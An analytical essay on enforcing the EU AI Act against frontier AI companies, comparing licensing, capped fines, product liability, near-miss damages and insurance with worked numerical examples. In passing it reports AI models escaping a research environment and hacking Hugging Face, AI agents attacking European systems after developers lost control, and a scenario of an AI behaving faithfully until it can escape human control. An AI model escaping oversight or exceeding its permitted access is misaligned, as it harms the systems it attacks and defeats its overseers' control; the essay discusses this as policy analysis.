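In November 2026, three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, where the leaders of the EU's member states meet. Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that systemic risk had changed dramatically during the year. They said the newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous hacking abilities, and AI systems had attacked European computer systems after their developers lost control of them.

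The letter's main demand was full enforcement of the Act and the Code. The Commission had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent incidents, and the signatories wanted it to follow up with the full range of increasingly severe measures, from evaluating models to removing them from the market and imposing fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so they wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computation a company has used and how its models performed in tests. They asked the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

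In an earlier letter, sent before the powers took effect in August, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve." Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. Acting early is especially important for biological risks and loss of control, where there may be no smaller accident first to show that a company's safety work is inadequate.

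The Commission and these campaigners agree that the Act's duties apply early enough to prevent harm, but they disagree about how the AI Office should respond when it doubts that a company is complying. The Commission prefers to start by talking to the company, while the campaigners think companies will take those talks seriously only if they expect an evaluation or a fine to follow.

### When the company judges its own risk

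The weakness of relying on the Act is that the company that profits from a release also decides whether the release is safe enough. The company defines the risk tiers and runs most of the tests. The Code requires it to describe in its framework whether input from governments affects the decision to proceed, but does not require that such input affect the decision.

The example from the case for licensing can show how much this matters. There, waiting for a test was worth 3.95 + 5*q*, where *q* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches. That assumed an authority would block every dangerous model the test caught. Now suppose the company runs the test and decides for itself, and that it holds back a share *h* of the dangerous models it catches. The value becomes

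3.95 + 5*qh*.

If the company's test is perfect and it always acts on the result, both shares equal 1 and the value is 8.95, the same as under a licence with the same test. If the test is perfect but the company holds back only nine in ten of the dangerous models it catches, the value falls to 8.45. If the test catches half of the dangerous models and the company holds back two in five of those, the value is 4.95, no better than releasing at once without a test.

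A company may also be better at testing its own model than an authority. Suppose the company catches 80% of dangerous models and holds back 90% of those, while an authority running its own tests catches only 50%. The company's process is worth 7.55 and the authority's 6.45. This is a serious argument for leaving testing to companies, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether to release a model. An authority could instead use the company's test results and refuse approval whenever they revealed a danger, which would be worth 7.95.

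Both shares also depend on the company's motives. A company eager to release a model can test it less thoroughly and so have fewer bad results to ignore. To prevent this, the Code requires state-of-the-art tests, random samples and, in many cases, outside evaluators. But according to the guidelines, outside evaluation is still developing, and evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. This makes the letter's demand for verification at least as important as its demand for tougher enforcement, because the AI Office cannot punish a company for a misleading report without detecting that it is misleading.

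The AI Office also needs enough people to read the reports. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team, according to Soares. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in that unit. They expected only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under the systemic-risk duties. That is a manageable number of companies, but each report may cover many tests and several kinds of risk.

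The AI Act lets a company launch a model on the planned date whether or not anyone has read its report, whereas under a licensing law a staff shortage would delay the launch until someone had reviewed the application. The Commission has an urgent power to keep a model off the market, but only if someone at the AI Office notices the danger and decides to act. For published weights, the review needs to happen before release, and neither the Act nor the Code guarantees that it will.

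## The case against licensing AI models

A licence would guarantee that someone reviews a model before its release. Opponents reply that the review would be of little use, because nobody yet knows how to do it well, and that the power to refuse a licence would do damage of its own. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford, give one of the most detailed versions of this argument in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They doubt both that licensing is technically possible and that a government could run it.

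Guha and colleagues also asked whether a licence would control the right thing. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots for an hour and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on making them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. If public sources give as much help as a chatbot, licensing chatbots prevents little, and a government might do better to control the laboratories and suppliers that an attacker needs.

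That comparison was about the chatbots of 2023. By August 2026, OpenAI was describing an unreleased model, Astra, as a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. Other OpenAI models had broken out of a research environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* A model's ability to hack is weak evidence that it could help someone make a pathogen, but it is now hard to argue that models add nothing to what people could already look up. The advice about laboratories and suppliers is still good, and a government could follow it with or without a licensing law.

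### Regulators know less than developers

To license a model, an authority needs a standard to judge it against. Car crash tests work because they imitate real crashes, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. Developers also keep changing their models, so the authority would have to decide how big an update must be to require a new licence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has started approving plans for limited changes to AI medical devices in advance. Those devices have narrow tasks, though, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the method would work for frontier models.

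*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions that make drug approval possible. A drug regulator deals with a fixed molecule, a known set of companies, trials it can observe, and harms such as liver damage that researchers have measured for decades. Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Testers may also miss a danger because nobody has imagined it. For instance, financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

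Ignorance also hampers enforcement of the AI Act, though under the Act an official's doubts do not keep a model off the market. But a licensing law might reduce that ignorance. Carpenter and Ezell describe economic models in which a company tests more because the regulator demands more evidence than the company itself would need. The company also has a reason to behave well, since its next product will need approval too. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a similar argument about drug companies, which need approval to sell a new drug.

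But better evidence helps an authority only if its staff understand it. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies. The AI Office would need far fewer, because there are far more banks than frontier AI companies, but its 145 staff would still be few for a licensing authority.

### Incumbents, capture and politics

Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He thinks Anthropic wants to frighten the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, removing competition from startups and open models. He has since compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the American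 state offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues for testing. He repeated the capture accusation in December 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

Medicine offers some evidence that requiring approval favors large companies. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, and a study in which new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers. The drug figure overstates the cost of approval because it includes research a company would need even without a regulator.

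Amodei replies that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. An EU licence could similarly cover only models with systemic risk. It would then apply to perhaps 5 to 15 providers, and a typical startup would never need one. The companies most at risk would be challengers close to the frontier, which would have to meet the same standard as Google with far less money. Exempting them would defeat the purpose of the licence, since their models could be nearly as dangerous as Google's.

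Politics may be a bigger problem than cost, as events in the United States in 2026 suggest. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Yet that month the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models through export controls. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models down for everyone. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6.

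The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that no one knew what had made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It called the result "a licensing system in disguise". In October the administration had still not published its framework, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

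Cato opposes an FDA for AI, partly because it expects officials to use approval to punish companies they dislike. But it considers the informal system worse, because under a formal one officials would have to give reasons and allow appeals. It wants Congress to write clear limits into law. The episode supports both sides, since officials who can hold up a release may do so arbitrarily, but a government without a licensing law may hold up releases anyway.

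### Openly published models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, monitor its users or repair the safeguards on other people's copies. A licensing rule that requires any of these abilities is in effect a ban on open publication.

Such a ban would have costs. Guha and colleagues point out that openness has helped outsiders find and fix security flaws. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access on its own moves the danger to places where governments see less of it. It proposes several layers of protection instead, including evaluations before release and legal responsibility for companies that distribute open models commercially. Much of the industry also opposes limits. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organized an open letter defending open-weight models. According to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), OpenAI and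 Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign.

A licensing law can treat forms of release differently. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which considers how approval could work under US law, distinguishes between approving a training run, the release of weights and access through an API. An authority could let a company sell access to a model while forbidding it to publish the weights, and could exempt less capable open models. Amodei says he too wants rules that leave room for open weights.

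For the most dangerous models, though, the critics are right that refusing a licence would be a ban on publishing. Supporters of licensing should admit this and defend the ban. Like any delay, it achieves less if people can already download an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

### Development would move elsewhere

Sacks warns that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Guha and colleagues expect companies to evade licences as they have evaded export controls. Governments controlled chips instead of software because software was so hard to track, and some companies then altered their products to avoid the controls.

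In the EU the objection is different, because the AI Act also covers providers based abroad, and a licence could do the same. A company could then avoid the licence only by not selling the model in Europe. Europeans would lose the benefits of the model, but if someone elsewhere used it to make a pathogen, the epidemic could still reach them. Access can matter a good deal. Kahn reports that after the American restriction on Fable in June, the British government began to assess how much losing the best models would harm its economy and security.

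Carpenter and Ezell also expect lighter rules abroad to attract laboratories, but they give two reasons for hope. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centers could notice it and tell a regulator. And countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. Europe once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States but moved toward the American standard, and many observers now consider European rules stricter. That shift took decades, however, and AI is developing faster than that.

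The Commission's existing powers have the same limit, since an order to withdraw a model from the EU market does not remove it from the rest of the world. This is a reason to seek international agreement, whichever system the EU chooses.

### False confidence

A licence might also make people less careful. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with a fictional story about Alice, who works on safety at an AI company and is worried about a model that has passed the official checks. Her manager, who has already let her spend two months on the problem, reminds her that part of her job is to get models through those checks, although everybody knows the rules are older than the technique that worries her. Any real company with a limited safety budget would face the same choice between the tests the law requires and the ones its own staff think matter.

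Approval could also weaken product liability. Under EU law, following mandatory safety rules can affect whether a court finds a product defective, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so a company might cite its licence in its defence. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that approval is no defence. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval exists alongside other forms of regulation in many fields.

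Outdated tests are harder to avoid. An agency that can change its own rules would keep tests more current than a legislature would, but it would still lag behind the research. The Code of Practice reduces the problem by specifying state-of-the-art tests instead of a fixed list, and a licensing law could do the same. But this would give the licensing authority more discretion, which worries people who fear political interference.

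### Product liability as an alternative

Many critics of licensing want courts to discipline AI companies instead. In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Constantin suggests that Europe made the same choice in 2025. This is only partly true, because the EU has also kept the AI Act's safety duties.

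The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a law from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault, and it covers software, including AI. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). A victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

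Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith counted three that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

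In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims still depend mainly on national law.

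The revised directive gives companies a better reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it has large gaps for catastrophes. It applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include some published models. In countries that keep the "development risk defense", such as Germany, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. A company could use this defense if its model had a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal. Finland excludes the defense, so the same company might be liable there.

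Even without these gaps, victims suing under product liability could not collect more than the company owns. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue.

### Charging companies for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes making companies pay before such a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of the victim's compensation.

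The payment would follow a "near miss". A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, describes this as a case where a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The harm must be small enough for the company to pay for without going bankrupt. The court would then add damages for the risk of the larger disaster, which the commentary calls "uninsurable" because no one could enforce a judgment after it happened.

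Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs €1,000 billion, and its developer owns €100 billion. The expected harm is €1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only €0.1 billion, so €0.9 billion of the risk falls on other people. If the model also has a 2% chance of causing a near miss, punitive damages of €45 billion would close the gap, since 2% of €45 billion is €0.9 billion. In general, if *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *L* the loss, *A* the company's assets and *n* the chance of a near miss, the damages need to be

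*p*(*L* − *A*) / *n*.

These damages must also be less than *A*, or the company could not pay them either.

| Chance of a near miss | Damages needed if the catastrophe costs €1,000 billion | Damages needed if it costs €10,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €9 billion | €99 billion |
| 2% | €45 billion | €495 billion |
| 0.1% | €900 billion | €9,900 billion |

A company with €100 billion could pay in only three of these six cases. The proposal works when near misses are much more common than catastrophes and the loss from a catastrophe is not too many times larger than what the company can pay. For a loss of €100 trillion, the near miss would have to be almost certain.

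Weil acknowledges in a post for LawAI that his method struggles with risks that are unlikely to give any warning. Some dangers might give one, such as when a model helps someone make a pathogen and the police find it before anyone releases it. That could count as a near miss if a court could identify a victim and a harm. Loss of control is a harder case. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil contrasts an AI system that reveals itself by doing limited harm with one that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control, which would leave a court with nothing to punish until it was too late.

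A court would also have to estimate *p*, the number experts disagree about most. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would cut the award to a tenth. Companies might learn to prevent small incidents without making large ones less likely, so a court would need to award the most damages for incidents that share their causes with a catastrophe. Since European courts generally limit damages to compensation, the EU would probably need new legislation to adopt the idea.

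### Compulsory insurance

Weil would combine near-miss damages with compulsory insurance. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The company would pay a premium before any harm occurred, and a careful insurer would charge more for a riskier model. The insurer would also help pay for an accident that a small company could not pay for itself.

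But an insurer only pays for losses up to the policy's limit. In the example above, a policy that covers €100 billion has a fair price of €0.1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. Requiring cover for the full €1,000 billion would correct the price, but perhaps no insurer could offer that much, in which case the company could not legally release the model. An insurer that examined the model before agreeing to cover it would in effect be a private licensing authority, and would find it just as hard to judge whether the model was safe.

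Insurance therefore avoids the problem of collecting after a catastrophe, but only up to the limit of the cover, and near-miss damages avoid it only when a suitable warning comes first. Neither covers the harm done by racing, where one company's progress makes its rivals hurry and take less care. Weil does not think courts could hold the first company responsible for the resulting accidents.

### The questions that divide the three views

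Supporters of licensing, supporters of full enforcement and opponents of licensing mostly agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and that companies should take precautions, but they disagree on four practical questions.

- Do fines deter? If a company would accept the risk of a fine in order to release first, the AI Act's duties lose much of their force. Critics who rely on damages face the same question.
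- Can an authority see danger in time? The Commission can act before harm only if a report, a test or a warning reaches it early enough.
- Can an authority stop a model? If it can, the case for approval before release is weaker.
- Can an authority tell a safe model from an unsafe one? If it cannot, a licence would hold back useful models, let dangerous ones through, or both.

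## Whether capped fines can deter a catastrophe

A fine deters a company if breaking the rule would cost it more, on average, than obeying it. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in his 1968 article "Crime and Punishment". He assumed that a possible offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a company has a one-in-four chance of paying a €100 million fine, the expected penalty is €25 million.

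An authority can therefore make up for catching few offenders by punishing them more heavily. If the chance of a fine falls by half, doubling the fine keeps the expected penalty the same. The AI Act limits how far an authority can do this, because its cap on fines does not rise as the chance of a fine falls.

### What Article 101 allows

Article 101 caps a fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

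The same cap covers every ground for a fine, from skipped safety work to withheld information. Christoph incorrectly gives a lower limit, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or access; the amended text of Article 101 on the European Commission's website contains no such limit. A lower limit would give a company in breach a reason to hide a bad test result, because the maximum fine for hiding it would be a third of the maximum for the breach it revealed. Under the single cap, the fine for concealment can be as large as the fine for the breach.

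When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with any promises the provider made in the Code of Practice or as binding commitments. It must also keep the fine proportionate. On Becker's reasoning, the breaches that are hardest to detect need the largest fines. Article 101 does not list difficulty of detection as a factor, but its requirement that fines be "dissuasive" gives the Commission some room to consider it.

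Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, which grow each day a company fails to comply, but it expressly authorizes only fines. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on fair competition for the largest digital platforms, does allow daily penalties. They can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). A company with an annual turnover of €30 billion could owe about €4 million a day until it complied. Under the AI Act, the Commission could fine a provider for ignoring a requested measure, but it would have to go through the whole fining procedure.

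### How the Commission imposes a fine

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the procedure. The Commission can investigate before it formally opens a case. Once it believes it can show a breach, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

The provider can also ask to see the evidence, and it receives the documents mentioned in the findings with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the complete file if they agree to keep it confidential. The provider can then challenge the Commission's decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

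The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continued, from the day it ended. An information request, an invitation to a structured dialogue or another investigative step restarts the five years, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court. Once its decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the money.

A company can't expect to escape a fine by stalling for a year or two. If it skipped a required test in 2027, the Commission could still fine it in 2031. But the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case, and the procedure doesn't tie the timing of a fine to the release of a model.

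### When the harm is larger than the company

The four factors in Shavell's 1984 article point in different directions for AI.

Two factors favor making companies pay for harm over setting safety rules. Companies know more about their own models than any authority does, and courts only have to act after an accident, whereas a regulator has to supervise every company. But so few companies provide systemic-risk models that the savings on supervision are small compared with the possible harm.

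The other two factors favor safety rules. A company might never be sued, since investigators may be unable to trace an epidemic to someone's conversations with a chatbot. And no AI company could pay in full for the damage from a large enough catastrophe. For the largest harms, this outweighs everything else on Shavell's list.

A judgment-proof company spends too little on making a catastrophe less likely, and it has no financial reason to make one smaller. Suppose the company owns €100 billion, and a faster emergency shutdown would cut the loss from €10 trillion to €1 trillion. That would save other people €9 trillion, but the company would gain nothing by paying for the shutdown system because it would be bankrupt either way.

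A capped fine creates the same problem for companies that could pay much more. A company with €100 billion in assets and €30 billion in turnover can lose at most €0.9 billion to a single fine, so it has no reason to fear a larger one.

### A worked example

Suppose that company is considering a €2 billion precaution, such as several more months of testing and much stronger protection for its model weights. The precaution would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs €10 trillion. That reduces expected harm by €10 billion, five times the cost of the precaution, so the company ought to take it.

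If the Commission could fine the company only after the catastrophe, the expected fine for skipping the precaution would be

0.001 × €0.9 billion = €0.9 million.

No company would spend €2 billion to avoid that. The fine would have to reach €2 trillion, about 67 times the company's annual turnover, to deter it. Removing the cap would not help, because the company does not have €2 trillion. Even if the Commission could take all €100 billion of its assets, the expected loss would be only €100 million.

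The AI Act instead allows the Commission to fine the company for the missing precaution, if the Act requires it. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of having to pay. The expected fine is then

0.5 × €0.9 billion = €450 million.

This is 500 times as much, because the fine no longer depends on a rare catastrophe. But it is less than a quarter of the cost of the precaution. Even if the Commission caught every breach, the company would save €1.1 billion by paying the fine.

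Lawmakers could close this gap with a higher cap on fines for breaches, combined with reliable detection. If the company had a 50% chance of having to pay, any fine above €4 billion would deter it from skipping the precaution. A €4 billion fine is about 13% of its turnover, which is very large, but the company could pay it. Fines for harm, by contrast, could not be made large enough at any cap.

Many precautions cost much less than €2 billion. For one that costs €200 million, the existing cap is high enough if the chance of paying exceeds 22%, since 200 divided by 900 is about 0.22. More generally, a maximum fine deters a company from skipping a precaution if

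*d* × *k* × *T* > *c*,

where *d* is the chance of having to pay, *k* the cap as a share of turnover, *T* the turnover and *c* the cost of the precaution.

Fining breaches can also deter a company that believes its model is safe, an advantage this arithmetic leaves out. Such a company will not worry about being punished for a catastrophe it does not expect. It may still worry about a fine for skipping a test, because the Commission can impose that fine even if the model turns out to be harmless. Deterrence then depends on the company's estimate of its chance of getting caught, rather than its estimate of a danger that experts disagree about.

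### How much difference a higher cap would make

Other EU laws allow larger fines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, caps fines at 4% of turnover. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes large online platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, caps them at 6% (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The table shows the most expensive precaution that a maximum fine could enforce under each cap, for the company with a turnover of €30 billion.

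| Chance of having to pay | AI Act (3%) | GDPR (4%) | DSA (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €90 million | €120 million | €180 million |
| 25% | €225 million | €300 million | €450 million |
| 50% | €450 million | €600 million | €900 million |
| 100% | €900 million | €1,200 million | €1,800 million |

None of the capped fines could induce a company to take the €2 billion precaution. The table shows that better detection can make up for a lower cap. The AI Act's cap with a 50% chance of payment deters as much as the DSA's with a 25% chance. Christoph notes that the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on models itself, while national authorities enforce the GDPR, and critics have accused some of them of being understaffed and inconsistent. A lower cap with one determined enforcer might therefore deter more than a higher cap with 27 uneven ones.

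The chance of having to pay a fine is always lower than the chance of discovery, because the Commission must also prove intent or negligence and win any court challenge. If it discovers 60% of breaches, proves intent or negligence in 80% of those and wins 90% of the resulting court cases, the chance of payment is 43%.

Delay can make a precaution much more expensive, because a company that tests for longer may lose customers to a rival. If waiting two months would cost the company in our example €1 billion in profit, no fine under the AI Act could make the wait worthwhile. This is a serious weakness of fines in a race between AI companies, where the most valuable precaution is often to wait.

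The cap also depends on a company's turnover, not on how dangerous its model is. Alphabet could face a fine of more than €9 billion, so even a 50% chance of paying would justify the €2 billion precaution. A new AI laboratory might have raised billions from investors but have a turnover of only €100 million. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, even if its model were as dangerous as Alphabet's. Fines are therefore weakest against companies that have little revenue so far and hope to catch up quickly.

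### What the Commission has fined online platforms

The European Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules on models. The closest precedent is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA). A list the Commission updated on 6 November 2026 gives the dates of its first three DSA fines.

| Company | Case opened | Date of fine | Fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | almost 24 months |
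| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | €200 million | 19 months |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | €550 million | 28 months |

The Temu case is the most useful for judging the AI Act, because the Commission punished the online marketplace for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and had seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal goods. When an independent organization hired by the Commission bought products anonymously, a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests.

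The AI Office could bring a similar case against a model provider that had tested its model carelessly. It would not need to wait for a catastrophe, just as the Commission did not have to show that a particular charger had burned down a house. But testing a charger is easier than testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Customers had also been buying from Temu throughout the investigation, so the Commission had evidence to collect.

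The fines were far below the cap. The largest, against AliExpress, was about 0.45% of its parent company Alibaba's 2025 revenue, which Startmag's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a huge fine* reports as €122 billion. The legal maximum is 6%. AliExpress still considers the fine disproportionate and plans to appeal, according to The Corner's *AliExpress hit with largest fine imposed to date*.

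Google's fine under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026 was larger, at €890 million, but amounted to less than 0.3% of Alphabet's turnover. Xinhua reports that a year earlier the Commission had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the same law.

A company that judges its risk by past fines would expect to pay much less than the legal maximum. If the Commission fined the company in the worked example at the AliExpress rate, the fine would be €135 million. That is less than the €200 million cost of the precaution, so the fine would not deter the company even if the company were certain to pay it.

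The Commission may well treat AI companies more severely. Article 101 makes gravity a factor in setting fines, and skipping a test for biological weapons is graver than failing to notice unsafe toys. The Commission called Temu's failure to assess its risks "particularly serious", so it would probably take a breach of the AI Act's similar duty seriously too. But until it first fines a model provider, companies can only guess how close to the cap it would go. An early fine near the maximum would change what they all expect, which is one reason campaigners care so much about the first cases.

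### What the fines changed

Temu and Meta both promised changes after the Commission acted. In October 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its own marketplace and reliable measurements of whether its safeguards work. Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). At the end of November, Meta avoided a fine by promising to make it easier to report illegal posts, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

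In these cases, enforcement corrected companies' behavior after the fact, which works when harm comes in small amounts over a long time. If Temu sells fewer dangerous chargers, that helps even if the change comes two years late. But if a model provider improves its tests two years after a pandemic, it is too late to prevent that pandemic. To prevent irreversible harm, fines have to make companies behave well from the start, and we can't tell from a list of enforcement cases how many companies did so because they feared a fine.

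There is some evidence that the threat of a fine alone was not enough. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, but the Commission said it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. Meta faced a possible fine of 6% of its turnover throughout that period. It can still contest the finding, and one company's conduct says little about the others, but Meta behaved as a company would if it thought a large fine unlikely.

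### How delay weakens a fine

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines will take longer. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the AI Office could open its first formal cases in December 2026 or January 2027, over the summer 2026 incidents with escaped AI agents.

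If those cases took as long as the three platform cases, the fines would come between mid-2028 and spring 2029. OpenAI might also dispute whether the Commission can fine it for an incident in July 2026, a few weeks before the power to fine took effect.

Appeals can add years to enforcement. The Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018 for restrictions it placed on makers of Android phones. A court reduced the fine to €4.1 billion in 2022, and Google's last appeal failed only in July 2026.

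Delay weakens deterrence less than it weakens correction. A company that knows it will pay in two years has a reason to comply today. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, a €0.9 billion fine in two years is equivalent to about €0.74 billion now. The chance of payment needed to make the company take the €200 million precaution therefore rises only from 22% to 27%.

A company in a close race may care much less about the future than this calculation assumes. Its managers might believe that whichever AI company leads in two years will earn enough to make any fine trivial, or that their own company will go bankrupt if it falls behind. In either case, the prospect of a fine in 2029 would do little to deter a release in 2027.

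### The political cost of fining American companies

Most of the companies the AI Office would want to deter are American, and fining one of them can start a trade dispute. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July while the United States was preparing new tariffs, Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reported. President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

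The Commission went ahead anyway, which is good evidence that it will fine American companies despite pressure. But pressure could still lead it to choose smaller fines or accept a company's promises instead. In the formula, this would lower both the size of the fine and the chance of paying it. The researchers and campaigners who wrote to the Commission before its AI powers took effect similarly argued that the system's credibility depended on the Commission using penalties when appropriate.

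The number of investigators also affects the chance that a company pays a fine. Soares reports that the AI Office's regulation and compliance team had 34 people in July 2026, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more staff for its new enforcement work, subject to the 2027 budget. For the company in the example, each extra percentage point in the chance of paying a maximum fine adds €9 million to the expected penalty.

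### What else a company could lose

A company that breaks the rules could lose access to the European market as well as being fined. If the company in the example earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it up to €7.5 billion in revenue. It would save some running costs, but the loss could still be several times the maximum fine.

Platforms have reacted quickly to this kind of threat. On 22 April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to order urgent measures over the TikTok Lite app, and within two days TikTok had decided to suspend the features at issue. None of the fines in the table produced a result that fast. The threat would be weaker against an AI company whose model Europeans already depended on.

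Investors can punish a company more heavily than the Commission can. If our company were worth €300 billion on the stock market, a 5% fall in its share price would cost shareholders €15 billion, more than sixteen times the maximum fine. A public finding that it had skipped a safety test might therefore matter more than the fine itself.

Whether investors would react this way depends on who was at risk. In a 2017 study of British financial firms, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that reputational damage cost shareholders about nine times as much as the fine, but only when the firm had wronged people it did business with, such as customers and investors. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly similarly found in 2005 that American companies that broke environmental laws lost share value roughly equal to their legal penalties, so their reputations seem to have suffered little.

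Most victims of an engineered pandemic would have no dealings with the company whose model made it possible. If AI investors behave like those in the two studies, they would punish a company much more for leaking its customers' data than for neglecting a test that protects everyone else. They might even reward it for releasing its model sooner. The comparison is imperfect because a pandemic could also kill the company's own shareholders, and no polluter in those studies posed that risk.

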